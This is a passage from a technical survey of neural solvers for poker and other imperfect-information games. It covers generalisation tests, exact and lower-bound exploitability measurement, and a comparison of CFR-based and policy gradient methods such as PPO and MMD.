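| Discounted CFR | 5 | 14 | 44 | 73 |
| Predictive CFR+ | 7 | 14 | 41 | 71 |
| NOA | 1 | 3 | 35 | over 512 |
| NPCFR | 2 | 4 | 21 | 44 |
| NPCFR with the changes from CFR+ | 2 | 4 | 19 | 50 |

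NPCFR was clearly faster than the standard methods within the 32 iterations it had trained for. It kept improving afterwards and reached 0.05 on iteration 44, but by then its lead over CFR+ had shrunk to ten iterations. NOA improved fastest at first but then stalled. Sychrovský and colleagues suspect that it continued to play badly at some information sets, since nothing forces its regret to fall.

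Fewer iterations do not always save time, because the network lengthens each one from roughly 10 milliseconds to 30. To reach a target of 0.1, the faster version of NPCFR needs about 570 milliseconds and CFR+ about 330. If a search also had to call a large value network on every iteration, then from the figures above, NPCFR would become faster than CFR+ once each call took more than about 17 milliseconds for a target of 0.1, or 78 milliseconds for a target of 0.05. Sychrovský and colleagues say a typical value network takes 10 to 100 milliseconds per call.

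These tests show that the learned parts generalise across games with different public cards and hand probabilities. But the test games came from the same generator as the training games, and the stacks and bet sizes never changed.

### Outside the training conditions

In a second paper, *Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (2025), Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues tested much longer runs. They applied the same approach to games in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss. In these games, low regret alone does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium, but a set of strategies with low regret and no correlation is close to one. They therefore trained NPCFR to reduce the correlation between the players' strategies.

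One family of games was two-player Leduc poker with a changed rule for ties. Tied players got back only a fraction of their bets, between zero and a half depending on the game, instead of the full amount. Training again covered 32 iterations, but the test ran for up to 262,144. The better version of NPCFR came within 0.00001 of equilibrium in 96% of the games, compared with 16% for the best standard method. In this case, the learned rule worked for thousands of times as many iterations as it had trained on.

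Changing the games was a harder test than running the methods for longer. Sychrovský, Schmid and colleagues trained their methods on variants of rock-paper-scissors in which two of the nine payoffs varied, then tested them on three-by-three games in which all nine payoffs were random. All the learned methods performed much worse. NOA apparently failed to converge, and NPCFR converged more slowly than the standard methods.

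The general-sum experiments had a similar outcome. Sychrovský, MacQueen and colleagues trained on three-by-three games in which one payoff varied between 0 and 1/2. Their method could no longer find Nash equilibria when that payoff lay between −1 and 0. Neither paper tested its poker-trained networks on games outside the training family, such as poker with deeper stacks or different bet sizes.

NPCFR's regret is guaranteed to shrink for any bounded predictions, however bad, so in a two-player zero-sum game an unfamiliar situation slows convergence but does not prevent it. Deep CFR lacks this protection. If its network predicts the wrong regrets for a pair of Queens, more iterations without data on that pair will not correct them.

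### How to test a solver for generalisation

The existing experiments suggest a more complete test. It should begin with a game small enough to measure exploitability exactly, such as Leduc poker, and withhold one kind of situation at a time:

| What to withhold | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | All pairs of Queens in Leduc | Apply a rule learned from other ranks |
| Betting lines | All second-round decisions after two checks | Adjust to a smaller pot than any in training |
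| Stack sizes | Train on stacks of 5 and 15 chips, test on 10 | Interpolate between known games |
| Stack sizes beyond the range | Train on 5 and 10 chips, test on 15 | Extrapolate to larger bets |
| Rules | Change the bet size or the payoff for ties | Use the rule as an input |

The withheld situations should have no close copies in the training data. Suits do not matter in Leduc, so a test that withholds a pair of Queens with the spade as the private card must also withhold the pair with the spade as the public card. Betting lines have similar duplicates, because the pot is the same after a raise and a call as after a check, a raise and a call. No other first-round line produces the same pot as two checks, so the test can withhold the second round after two checks. This removes 90 information sets per player, or 19% of the total.

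To generalise across stack sizes or rules, the model needs an input that describes them. Li and colleagues used no-limit Leduc games with stacks of 5, 10 and 15 chips to measure convergence rather than transfer, but the same games would suit this test. Tree-based models trained on the smaller stacks would probably have trouble with the largest, because a decision tree treats any value beyond its training range like the nearest value inside it.

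The solver should still play the whole game when cards or betting lines are withheld, and delete only the training samples from the withheld information sets. It should delete them for both players and from both the regret and average-strategy memories. The model then has to extrapolate in those situations during training, and the strategies in the rest of the game adapt to how it plays them. Removing the deals would change the game, which may have happened in the Leduc experiment.

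The result needs several baselines. The first is the same model trained on everything, with exploitability $e_{\text{full}}$. The second uses that fully trained model but plays all actions with equal probability in the withheld situations, as a table without data would, and has exploitability $e_{\text{uniform}}$. If $e_{\text{held}}$ is the exploitability of the model trained without the withheld samples, a simple score is

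$$G=\frac{e_{\text{uniform}}-e_{\text{held}}}{e_{\text{uniform}}-e_{\text{full}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the missing data did not hurt the model's play, 0 means that the model did no better than random play in the withheld situations, and a negative score means that it did worse. The score is informative only if random play in those situations clearly worsens results, so that the denominator is large compared with the variation between runs.

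Running tabular CFR on the same samples can also show how much of the exploitability comes from too little sampling. Another useful baseline is interpolation, which copies or averages the play of the most similar hands. A network that cannot beat simple interpolation has not learned much about the structure of the game.

Kuhn poker shows why the choice of game matters. Suppose the training data omits player two's decision when holding the Queen and facing a bet. Interpolating between the Jack and the King would give a calling probability of one half, the same as a table with no data. If player two plays perfectly otherwise, the resulting strategy is exploitable for 1/36 of a chip in both cases, so a test on this game cannot distinguish sensible interpolation from having no data.

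After training, the tester can investigate the cause of a failure by replacing the model's play in the withheld situations with that of the fully trained model and measuring exploitability again. If exploitability falls almost to $e_{\text{full}}$, the mistakes were confined to the withheld situations. If it stays high, the missing data also damaged play elsewhere.

Value networks need a slightly different test because their inputs are belief states. In *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019) left one public state out of training and measured the network's loss on it. They concluded that their networks generalised well in all three games they studied, though least well in Goofspiel.

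Loss alone can be misleading, because a belief state may have more than one correct set of values. In matching pennies, if player one chooses heads and tails equally often, every reply by player two is equally good. If player two always guesses heads, heads is worth −1 to player one and tails is worth +1, and these values are reversed if player two always guesses tails. A network could output one correct set of values and still have a large loss when measured against the other. The final test should therefore be the exploitability of the strategy that the search produces with the network.

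The number of training runs should depend on how much the results vary. As a rule of thumb, detecting a difference $d$ between two methods takes about $16\,(s/d)^2$ runs of each, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. The standard deviation in Brown and colleagues' flop hold'em runs was 2.25 mbb/g, so four runs of each method would be enough to detect a difference of 5 mbb/g. If the margin of 0.045 that Cai and colleagues report for Deep CFR in Leduc is a standard deviation, detecting a difference of 0.03 would take 36 runs of each method.

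Five runs are common in this field, and *Model-free Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization with Bootstrap Learning* plots five with different random seeds. That is too few for withheld situations, where a model may learn the right rule in some runs but not in others. If one run in five fails badly on average, the chance of seeing no such failure is about a third with five runs and about 1% with twenty. Training in Leduc takes little compute, so at least twenty runs per case would be reasonable, and a plot of every run would be more useful than an average.

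Researchers should also repeat the test with different situations withheld. Leduc has nine combinations of private and public rank, and withholding each in turn would show whether two Queens are a special case or whether pairs are difficult in general. Researchers should tune the model on some of these cases and report results on others. If they choose the settings that give the lowest exploitability on the full game, information about the withheld situations leaks into training.

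## Measuring a solver and what small poker games leave untested

Researchers rarely withhold situations from training. They usually train a solver on the whole game, then report its exploitability if the game is small or its match results if the game is large. How well either result measures generalisation depends on the size of the game and the measurement method.

### How large the test games are

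The table counts the information sets of both players together. Histories include finished games.

| Game | Information sets | Histories |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | 58 |
| Leduc poker | 936 | 9,457 |
| Liar's Dice, one four-sided die each | 1,024 | 8,181 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 19.9 billion |
| Dark Hex, 3 × 3 | 6.1 million | 19.1 billion |
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 236 million |
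| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 27.1 billion |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3 × 3 | 27.3 million | 29.3 billion |
| Flop hold'em | 1.5 billion | 4.3 trillion |
| Limit hold'em | over 10^14 | over 10^17 |

The three smallest games split their information sets equally between the two players, with 6 each in Kuhn poker, 468 in Leduc and 512 in the small version of Liar's Dice. Papers report either 468 or 936 for Leduc, depending on whether they count one player's sets or both players'.

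The five games in the middle come from *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025), which also lists how 24 earlier papers evaluated their methods. Eighteen of those papers reported exact exploitability in Leduc, and none reported it for a game with more than 24,576 information sets. The list does not include Deep CFR, whose exploitability Brown and colleagues measured in flop hold'em.

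### Why Leduc barely tests generalisation

A Leduc player has at most three actions at each of 468 information sets, so a regret table for one player holds at most 1,404 numbers. Players can fold only when facing a bet and can raise only twice per round, so the total is actually 1,092. Suits never matter in Leduc, and merging information sets that differ only by suit leaves 144 sets and 336 numbers.

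Both Xu and colleagues and *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* used networks with three hidden layers of 64 units in this game. Such a network has 2 × 64 × 64 = 8,192 weights between its hidden layers alone, almost six times the upper limit for the table and 24 times the 336 numbers that matter. It may still learn general patterns, but it has room to memorise the whole table, and low exploitability does not show which it did.

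Training also covers the whole game, because ten million plays reach each of Leduc's 5,520 possible endings about 1,800 times on average.

In flop hold'em, by contrast, Deep CFR's average-strategy network covers about 14,700 information sets per parameter. It has 98,948 parameters and covers both players' information sets, while each player's advantage network covers half as many. Merging hands that differ only in suit would divide these ratios by at most 24, still leaving over 300 information sets per parameter, far too many to memorise.

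The five games of Rudolph and colleagues fall in between, with 11 to 52 information sets per weight, counting the 524,288 weights between the three 512-unit hidden layers of their networks. Each training run lasted 10 million steps. Three of the games have more than 10 million information sets, so no run on those games could visit them all.

Rudolph and colleagues argue that small and large games require different skills. A solver needs almost exact equilibrium probabilities at the few situations it revisits constantly in a small game, whereas in a large game it needs good play, though not exact probabilities, at a vast number of situations it has never visited.

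Solvers can rank differently on the two skills. Suppose one solver is almost perfect wherever it has training data and plays randomly elsewhere, while another makes small mistakes everywhere. The first solver would win a comparison in Leduc and probably lose one in hold'em.

### What small games are good for

The main advantage of a small game is that researchers can measure a solver exactly. They compute the trained network's action probabilities at every information set and remove illegal actions. A program then finds the best response by working backwards from the endings. At each of the exploiting player's information sets, it adds up the payoff of each action over all the histories in the set, weighted by the probability that the opponent's and nature's moves lead there, and picks the action with the highest total. The result contains no sampling noise and does not depend on which opponents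 are chosen.

Exploitability has to be calculated in the real game, because a strategy can be unexploitable within a learned model or an abstraction and still lose heavily outside it. The solver in *NashDreamer* learns a model of the game and trains inside it, but its reported exploitability is calculated with the true rules.

Experiments on small games are also quick to repeat. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) report in *Approximate Exploitability* that computing a best response to a Leduc strategy stored in a table takes 30 microseconds. Researchers therefore have time for dozens of runs, or for the withheld-card tests described earlier.

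A known answer also helps to find bugs. If the exploitability of tabular CFR levels off above zero in Kuhn poker, the program is wrong, because theory guarantees convergence. After rewriting neural fictitious self-play for a different software library, Rudolph and colleagues used Leduc to check that the old and new versions produced similar exploitability curves.

If a neural solver stops improving in Leduc, it may contain a bug, or its network may lack the precision needed for a small game. Replacing one network at a time with exact values can show where the error comes from. Poor results in Leduc are therefore a reason to investigate a method but not enough to reject it for large games.

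### Matches between solvers

When a game is too large to calculate exploitability exactly, researchers often let solvers play each other, but the results can fail to show which solver is least exploitable. Suppose four programs enter a rock-paper-scissors tournament: one always plays rock, one always plays paper, one always plays scissors, and one picks at random with equal probability. All four score zero on average, although the first three are as exploitable as possible and the fourth is unexploitable. If a second rock player enters, the paper player has the highest average score.

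Match results between poker programs don't reliably show how exploitable the programs are. Slumbot beat Act1 in the 2016 computer poker competition, but when Lisý and Bowling tested both against an opponent built to find weaknesses, Act1 lost less. In limit hold'em, where exact exploitability can just about be computed, Moravčík and colleagues describe its relationship to match results as "indiscernible". Tournament rankings can also change with details such as a cap on winnings.

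An equilibrium strategy is poor at exposing a weak opponent because it isn't designed to exploit one. Timbers and colleagues trained A2C, a policy gradient method, on Leduc poker and played the resulting strategy against a nearly perfect CFR+ strategy. CFR+ won 0.72 chips per hand, only 30% of the 2.39 that a worst-case opponent would have won. The A2C strategy was slightly more exploitable than random play.

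Results against rule-based opponents are even easier to misread. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a brittle program can score well against such opponents by exploiting their particular flaws. The five opponents that Xu and colleagues used in flop hold'em estimate their chances of winning as if the other player's cards were random, whatever that player has bet. A solver that never bluffed could do well against them, because they would keep calling its bets on strong hands when a competent player would fold.

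Xu and colleagues compare their win rates with five chips per hand, which counts as a significant gap in professional matches. But that standard comes from games between experts, and winning by the same amount against an opponent that follows fixed rules is much easier.

Matches measure playing strength directly and work in games of any size. They are most informative when the opponents are strong, varied and publicly available, so that other researchers can use the same ones. Rudolph and colleagues note that papers on large games rarely test against the same opponents, which makes their results hard to compare.

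### Opponents built to find weaknesses

A better test for large games is an opponent that knows the solver's strategy and tries to exploit it. Because this opponent plays a legal strategy, it cannot win more on average than a worst-case opponent would, so its average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

Local best response, Lisý and Bowling's one-step-lookahead opponent, keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 hands the solver might hold. After every action by the solver, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. It chooses its own action by assuming that both players will check or call for the rest of the hand.

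Let $P$ be the pot, $c$ the amount needed to call and $w$ the chance of winning at showdown. Folding is worth zero and calling is worth $wP-(1-w)c$. If a bet of $b$ makes the solver fold with probability $f$, and $w'$ is the chance of winning against the hands that stay in, the bet is worth

$$fP+(1-f)\big[w'(P+b)-(1-w')(c+b)\big].$$

For example, suppose the pot holds 600 chips, there is nothing to call and local best response has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 240 chips. If the solver would fold to a bet of 300 half the time, and local best response would win 25% of the time when called, betting is worth 300 chips, so local best response bets.

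The bound can be well below the true value. Against a player who always calls, with stacks of 200 big blinds, the best reply is to wait until all the cards are out, then go all-in with the better half of hands. These win three-quarters of the time, for an average gain of ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34 when it could bet in every round, because it went all-in as soon as its chance of winning passed 50%. When Lisý and Bowling made it call through the first two rounds, it won 49.

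Another of their tests shows how much the choice of bets matters. They used a program with no card abstraction that could only fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. Within that four-action game, the program was exploitable for 90 mbb/g, yet local best response lost 536 mbb/g to it. With dozens of bet sizes in the last two rounds, local best response won 2,403 mbb/g. A program that beats local best response, as DeepStack did, may therefore still have serious weaknesses.

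Timbers and colleagues replaced the hand-written rules with a learned opponent. Once the solver's strategy is fixed, the game becomes an ordinary one-player problem, so reinforcement learning can look for the best reply. Their method combines a network with a tree search, which samples the solver's hidden cards with the correct probabilities given its strategy. They tested it in hold'em on three simple strategies whose exploitability is known. The table shows how much of that exploitability each method found:

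| Strategy | Learned opponent | Local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always call | 69% | 99.1% |
| Random actions | 98.9% | 64.6% |

The paper calls this game no-limit hold'em in the text but limit hold'em in the results caption. The figures fit the limit game, since always calling loses 2.33 big blinds summed over both players, compared with 100 in the no-limit calculation above.

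Neither method is reliably better, so a careful evaluator would run both and report the higher result. In Leduc, the learned opponent that used a network found 86% of a random player's exploitability and 93% of the A2C strategy's.

A lower bound can also rank two solvers in the wrong order. Suppose their true exploitabilities are 100 and 120 mbb/g, and the exploiting opponent achieves 95% of the first value and 70% of the second. The reported figures would be 95 and 84, so the worse solver would look better.

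Sometimes the exploiter learns nothing. In chess, Timbers and colleagues' method beat an early version of a program but none of the later ones. They suspect that it never won a game against the later versions and so had no wins to learn from. When an exploiter fails, researchers should therefore check that it can beat a strategy with a known weakness.

Learned exploiters also take a lot of computation. In Leduc, one took 150 seconds to train, five million times as long as the exact calculation for a strategy stored as a table. *NashPG* (2025) describes a version that needs less computation, for large games including hold'em. It trains a new PPO opponent for 10,000 updates at each checkpoint. If the solver searches during play, as DeepStack does, it must also run new searches for every hand against the exploiter.

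Exploitability, even when it is exact, does not distinguish a weakness that any opponent would notice from one that takes enormous effort to find. Timbers and colleagues suggest also recording how much training the exploiter needed. In their experiments with Go, giving the tested program more time to search did not remove its weakness, but the exploiter took much longer to find it.

### Traps in the reported figures

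Some papers add the two players' exploitabilities and others average them, so this is the first thing to check. A single paper may do both. Brown and colleagues report 37 mbb/g both for Deep CFR in flop hold'em and for neural fictitious self-play in Leduc, but the first figure is a sum and the second is an average. Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability as an average, but the formula in their software description gives the sum. Some papers avoid the confusion by calling the sum NashConv.

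Units also vary. An exploitability of 0.1 chips is serious in Kuhn poker, where a player can lose at most two chips, but much less so in Leduc, where the maximum loss is 13.

How much faster one solver appears than another depends on the unit used to measure speed. Xu and colleagues plot exploitability against the number of plays, which suits a program that learns from real games and can play only a limited number of them. For someone with a fast simulator, hours matter more. Deep CFR's lead over neural fictitious self-play was smaller when measured in hours than in samples, because both methods spent most of their time training networks.

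Iterations are no better as a common unit, because an external-sampling traversal finishes many lines of play and an outcome-sampling traversal only one.

Random variation becomes a larger problem when researchers try many settings and report the best. Suppose 50 settings are equally good and each gets three runs. The best three-run average will look better than the true value by about 1.3 times the standard deviation of a single run. Researchers can remove this bias by rerunning the chosen settings with new random seeds and reporting only the new runs.

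Rudolph and colleagues tested seven methods on five games, trying 50 settings with three seeds each for every pairing of method and game. They then ran the best five settings from each pairing with ten new seeds each and reported those results separately. In these 7,000 runs, plain policy gradient methods did best.

A competing method's results also depend on who implements it. Brown and colleagues implemented neural fictitious self-play with the same network design as Deep CFR, and their version reached a much lower exploitability in Leduc than the method's inventors had reported. Tuning only the new method, as Xu and colleagues did, can also give it an apparent advantage. Settings that work well in one game may work poorly in another, so a fair comparison gives every method the same number of tuning attempts on each game.

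### Exact exploitability in five larger games

Until recently, few researchers could measure exact exploitability in games with millions of information sets, because the necessary programs were hard to write. Rudolph and colleagues released a free package, exp-a-spiel, that measures it in five such games.

Four of the games are versions of phantom tic-tac-toe and Dark Hex, board games with hidden pieces that were also used to test ESCHER. A player who tries to use an occupied cell learns that it is taken. The player then chooses again in the ordinary versions but loses the turn in the "abrupt" versions.

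The fifth game is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. Players must make the 20 possible bids in increasing order, so each set of bids gives exactly one bidding history, and there are 2²⁰ histories. A player can have 15 different rolls, so there are 15 × 2²⁰, or 15.7 million, information sets.

Walking through the whole game tree would take too long or use too much memory, so exp-a-spiel uses a more compact description called the sequence form. A sequence is everything one player has seen and done up to some point. Each strategy becomes a list with one number per sequence, the product of that player's own action probabilities along it. If $x$ and $y$ are the two players' lists, player one's expected payoff is

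$$x^{\top}Ay,$$

where each entry of the matrix $A$ holds the payoff for a pair of sequences, weighted by the probability of the chance events.

In Kuhn poker, suppose player one bluffs with a Jack a third of the time and player two calls with a Queen a third of the time. The deal has probability 1/6 and player one loses two chips, so the matrix entry is 1/6 × (−2) = −1/3. This line of play contributes 1/3 × (−1/3) × 1/3 = −1/27 of a chip to player one's expected payoff.

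The package first converts both strategies into this form. It then computes $Ay$, which gives the value of each of player one's sequences against player two's strategy, and does the same for player two. The matrix $A$ is too large to store, so the package computes its entries as needed. In the board games, it divides the work between processor threads according to the first two moves. Finally, it works backwards through each player's own decisions and picks the best action at each. This step takes time proportional to the number of information sets, which in the board games is over a thousand times smaller than the number of histories.

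On a 24-core machine, a best-response calculation took 11 seconds for the large Liar's Dice game, 27 for each version of phantom tic-tac-toe and 47 for each version of Dark Hex. OpenSpiel, the standard open-source library for research on such games, ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 gigabytes.

Other researchers have begun to use the package. *NashDreamer* uses it for phantom tic-tac-toe, and *NashPG* for the abrupt versions of both board games. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that 3 × 3 is the largest size of abrupt Dark Hex for which computing exact exploitability is practical.

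### What the five games leave out

The most important omission is poker. All five games end in a win, a loss or, in tic-tac-toe, a draw, so they have no stacks, pots or bet sizes and cannot test whether a solver handles an unfamiliar bet or a different stack. No new public cards appear during play, and four of the games have no chance events.

Those four games are also similar to one another, as Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge. Ordinary 3 × 3 Dark Hex is a particularly limited test because the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins. The second player loses to it whatever they do, so every second-player strategy has an exploitability of zero, and exploitability measures only how well the first player plays.

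The games suit some hybrids better than others. A network can supply millions of action probabilities quickly, but a solver that searches during play needs a separate search for each public situation. Searching all million bidding histories in the large Liar's Dice game would take about 12 days at one second per search. In the board games almost nothing is public, so a public belief state would have to include a huge number of possible move histories.

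Tabular methods can also still solve all five games, so none of them requires a neural network. After 512 iterations, discounted CFR had an exploitability of about 0.001 or less in each of the board games, which makes its strategies accurate references for testing a network.

Poker games of intermediate size could also serve as tests. Leduc's rules with a full 52-card deck would give each player 39,936 information sets, or 2,574 after merging suits, and the game would still be small enough for exact measurement. Adding bet sizes or betting rounds would make it larger and closer to hold'em.

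### A checklist for judging a paper's claim

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Could the network memorise the game? | Far more information sets than parameters, after merging equivalent hands |
| Did training cover everything? | Fewer plays than situations, or situations deliberately withheld |
| Is the exploitability exact? | A best response in the real game, with the unit stated and the players' figures clearly summed or averaged |
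| If it is a lower bound, how good was the exploiter? | Several exploiters, each tested on a strategy with known exploitability |
| If there were only matches, who were the opponents? | Strong, varied and public opponents, with margins of error |
| Did every method get the same chance? | Equal tuning for all methods, and results in both samples and hours |
| Could the result be luck? | New seeds after tuning, with every run shown |
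| Does the learned part deserve the credit? | A comparison in which only that part changes |
| Does the claim go beyond the test? | New stacks, bets or rules in the experiments if the paper claims to handle them |

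## Choosing between a hybrid and a plain policy gradient method

Some alternatives to neural CFR do not compute regrets. Some of these repeatedly train a best response to older strategies. Others are policy gradient methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which many researchers long dismissed because self-play can cycle through strategies. Recent results show that PPO can compete with neural CFR, particularly when a program can learn only from individual plays of the game.

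### Training best responses to older strategies

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, computes a best response to the average of all earlier strategies and then adds that response to the average. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who starts with rock keeps adding paper until scissors would do equally well against the average. Over time the average approaches an equal mix of the three. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) implements fictitious play with two networks. One learns a best response by reinforcement learning, and the other learns the average strategy by imitating the first network's past actions.

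PSRO (policy-space response oracles) keeps a list of strategies and plays them against one another. It finds the equilibrium of the small game in which each player picks a strategy from the list, then trains a best response to that mixture and adds it to the list. If the list for rock-paper-scissors starts with only rock, the best response is paper. The equilibrium with rock and paper is to always play paper, so the next response is scissors. With all three on the list, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new strategy can beat it.

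A large game may need a far longer list, and each addition requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. Rudolph and colleagues see this amount of computation, combined with slow convergence, as the main weakness of best-response methods.

### How regularisation stops the cycling

Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) is a policy gradient method with regularisation built in. At each decision it chooses the next strategy by solving

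$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a)\;-\;\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)\;-\;\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

Here $q(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ when both players continue with their current strategies, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$ measures how far $\pi$ is from $\rho$. The first term favours actions with high values. The second pulls the strategy towards a reference strategy $\rho$, the "magnet", which usually plays all actions equally often. The third keeps the new strategy close to the current one, and a larger step size $\eta$ allows bigger changes. The solution is

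$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\;\propto\;\Big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q(a)}\Big]^{\frac{1}{1+\alpha\eta}}.$$

Matching pennies, in which player two tries to guess player one's choice, is simple enough to follow by hand. Let $x$ and $y$ be the logarithms of the two players' odds of choosing heads, so that both are zero at equilibrium. Close to the equilibrium, one update with a uniform magnet gives

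$$x'=\frac{x-\eta y}{1+\alpha\eta},\qquad y'=\frac{y+\eta x}{1+\alpha\eta}.$$

The terms $-\eta y$ and $+\eta x$ make the players circle the equilibrium as each reacts to the other, while the denominator pulls both back towards it. Each update multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, $x^2+y^2$, by $(1+\eta^2)/(1+\alpha\eta)^2$.

Without the magnet, $\alpha$ is zero and this factor is above 1 for any step size, so the players spiral away from equilibrium. With $\eta=0.1$, 100 updates leave them 1.64 times as far away as they started. Adding a magnet of strength $\alpha=0.1$ reduces their distance to 0.61 times its starting value over the same 100 updates. With $\eta=0.5$, this magnet is too weak and the players spiral outwards again. For $\alpha$ below 1, convergence requires $\eta<2\alpha/(1-\alpha^2)$, a limit of roughly twice the magnet's strength when $\alpha$ is small.

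When MMD converges, the current strategy itself approaches the equilibrium, so the program needs no average-strategy network or store of old networks. Rudolph and colleagues cite earlier work in which a tabular version of MMD performed about as well as CFR.

The magnet is the equilibrium in matching pennies but not in most games, where a fixed magnet leads to the equilibrium of a slightly different game. Gravel's regularised search has the same drawback. One remedy is to reduce $\alpha$ and $\eta$ together during training.

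Another option is to move the magnet, or reference strategy, during training. Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) does this, and DeepMind used it to train DeepNash, the Stratego program in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). According to Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*, R-NaD repeats three steps. It changes the payoffs to penalise departures from the reference strategy, learns until play settles at the equilibrium of the changed game, and then makes that equilibrium the new reference. As the reference approaches an equilibrium of the original game, the penalty at that equilibrium approaches zero.

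PPO instead limits its updates by measuring how much more or less likely an action has become since the program collected its data, and not rewarding changes beyond a set ratio. With a limit of 20%, if the strategy chose a good action 30% of the time, PPO doesn't reward raising that above 36% until the program has played new games.

Rudolph and colleagues point out that PPO already has counterparts to all three terms of MMD: it maximises payoff, usually includes an entropy bonus, and limits the size of updates. They suspect that PPO did badly in earlier comparisons mostly because researchers who expected it to fail had not tuned it well. The entropy bonus that works in these games is also larger than is usual for single-player problems, so an ordinary hyperparameter search could miss it.

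### Regret inside the policy gradient

The two families are closer than their histories suggest. Suppose a strategy is a softmax of scores, so that each action's probability is proportional to $e^{\theta(I,a)}$. The derivative of player $i$'s expected payoff with respect to one score is

$$\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial\theta(I,a)}=\pi_i(I)\,\sigma(I,a)\,r(I,a),$$

where $r(I,a)$ is the counterfactual regret from CFR. A policy gradient is therefore a regret multiplied by two further numbers, the player's own probability of reaching the decision and the current probability of the action.

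Both factors can slow learning. For example, suppose player two in Kuhn poker holds the Queen and faces a bet from an opponent who plays at random. If player two calls half the time, the regret for calling is 1/12 and the gradient is 1/24. If player two calls only 1% of the time, the regret nearly doubles to 0.165, but the gradient falls by a factor of about 25 to 0.00165, so the strategy changes more slowly even though changing it would gain more.

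Neural replicator dynamics removes the second factor, so it adjusts each score by the advantage itself, however rarely the strategy chooses the action. If the scores are stored in a table and the step size is fixed, the scores become running totals of advantages and the strategy is their softmax. This rule, known as Hedge, is an established alternative to regret matching and has its own regret guarantee. Actor-critic hedge uses the same rule in a PPO-style training loop, in which a network outputs the scores and training stops pushing a score that has moved too far.

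Regret policy gradients reduce the sum of the positive advantages at each decision. With the action values held fixed, raising the strategy's average value lowers every advantage by the same amount, so the update is just an ordinary policy gradient multiplied by the number of actions with positive advantages.

MMD also fits this pattern. With a uniform magnet and scores that start at zero, its solution after $t$ updates is a softmax of

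$$\sum_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\eta\,q_k(a)}{(1+\alpha\eta)^{\,t-k+1}}.$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, this is Hedge. Otherwise old values fade, and with $\alpha=\eta=0.1$ they lose half their weight every 70 updates. In CFR, shrinking all the regrets equally changes nothing, because regret matching uses only their ratios. Here, shrinking the scores in the softmax pulls the strategy towards uniform play, which produces the damping in matching pennies.

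An important remaining difference is that CFR leaves out the player's own reach probability when it weights regrets, whereas a policy gradient learner gets no data from a decision it never reaches. An entropy bonus keeps some probability on every action, so the learner continues to visit the whole game.

### Seven algorithms on five games

Rudolph and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested whether well-tuned generic methods can match those designed for games. They compared four specialised methods with PPO, MMD and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO that trains its value function in separate phases. They used the five games for which their package computes exact exploitability.

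Every run lasted 10 million steps. The researchers tried 50 settings of each method on each game, then ran a final round with new random seeds. They made each setting by multiplying most of the default values by random powers of two. The 7,000 runs took over 345,000 processor hours in all.

| Method | Origin | Exploitability results |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG, MMD | Generic policy gradients | Best overall, and roughly equal to one another |
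| R-NaD | Regularised policy gradient | Close to the best in some games, usually worse |
| NFSP | Fictitious play | Close to the best in some games, usually worse |
| PSRO | Best responses to an equilibrium mixture | Mostly uncompetitive, with occasional success in Dark Hex |
| ESCHER | CFR | Uncompetitive in all five games |

In matches between the trained strategies, the generic methods also beat or equalled every other method. PSRO occasionally succeeded in ordinary 3 × 3 Dark Hex, where some runs found an exact equilibrium. The first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins that game, so PSRO only has to find it among its best responses.

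Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question. They tested only one method of each specialised kind, and four of their five games resemble one another. A different training length or range of settings could also change how the methods rank. In preliminary experiments, all the methods were still improving after 10 million steps.

Two further details could have exaggerated the generic methods' advantage. Their default entropy bonus came from the earlier work on MMD, which had already tested it on two of the same five games, while the other methods started from library or repository defaults. ESCHER must also split its experience between a value network and a regret network, so a short training run may handicap it more than PPO. Neither detail seems likely to explain losses in every game.

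### Why Xu and colleagues found the opposite

Xu and colleagues' neural CFR methods did better than two older policy gradient methods in all but the simplest games. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they barely overlap:

| | Rudolph and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CFR-based methods | ESCHER | DREAM, Deep CFR with outcome sampling and two new methods |
| Policy gradient methods | PPO, PPG, MMD, R-NaD | Two older methods |
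| Information sets, where exploitability is exact | 6.0 to 27.3 million | 12 to 81,027 |
| Training | 10 million steps | 10 million games |
| Tuning | 50 settings for every method in every game | New methods only |

The two studies have only one method in common, NFSP, and one family of games, Liar's Dice, which they tested in different sizes. They also differ greatly in the amount of training relative to the size of the game. Xu and colleagues played over 120 games per information set even in the largest of their small games, while Rudolph and colleagues' budget allowed between 0.4 and 1.7 steps per information set. Xu and colleagues therefore mostly measured precision in situations the solver had seen many times, while Rudolph and colleagues measured play in situations it had rarely or never seen.

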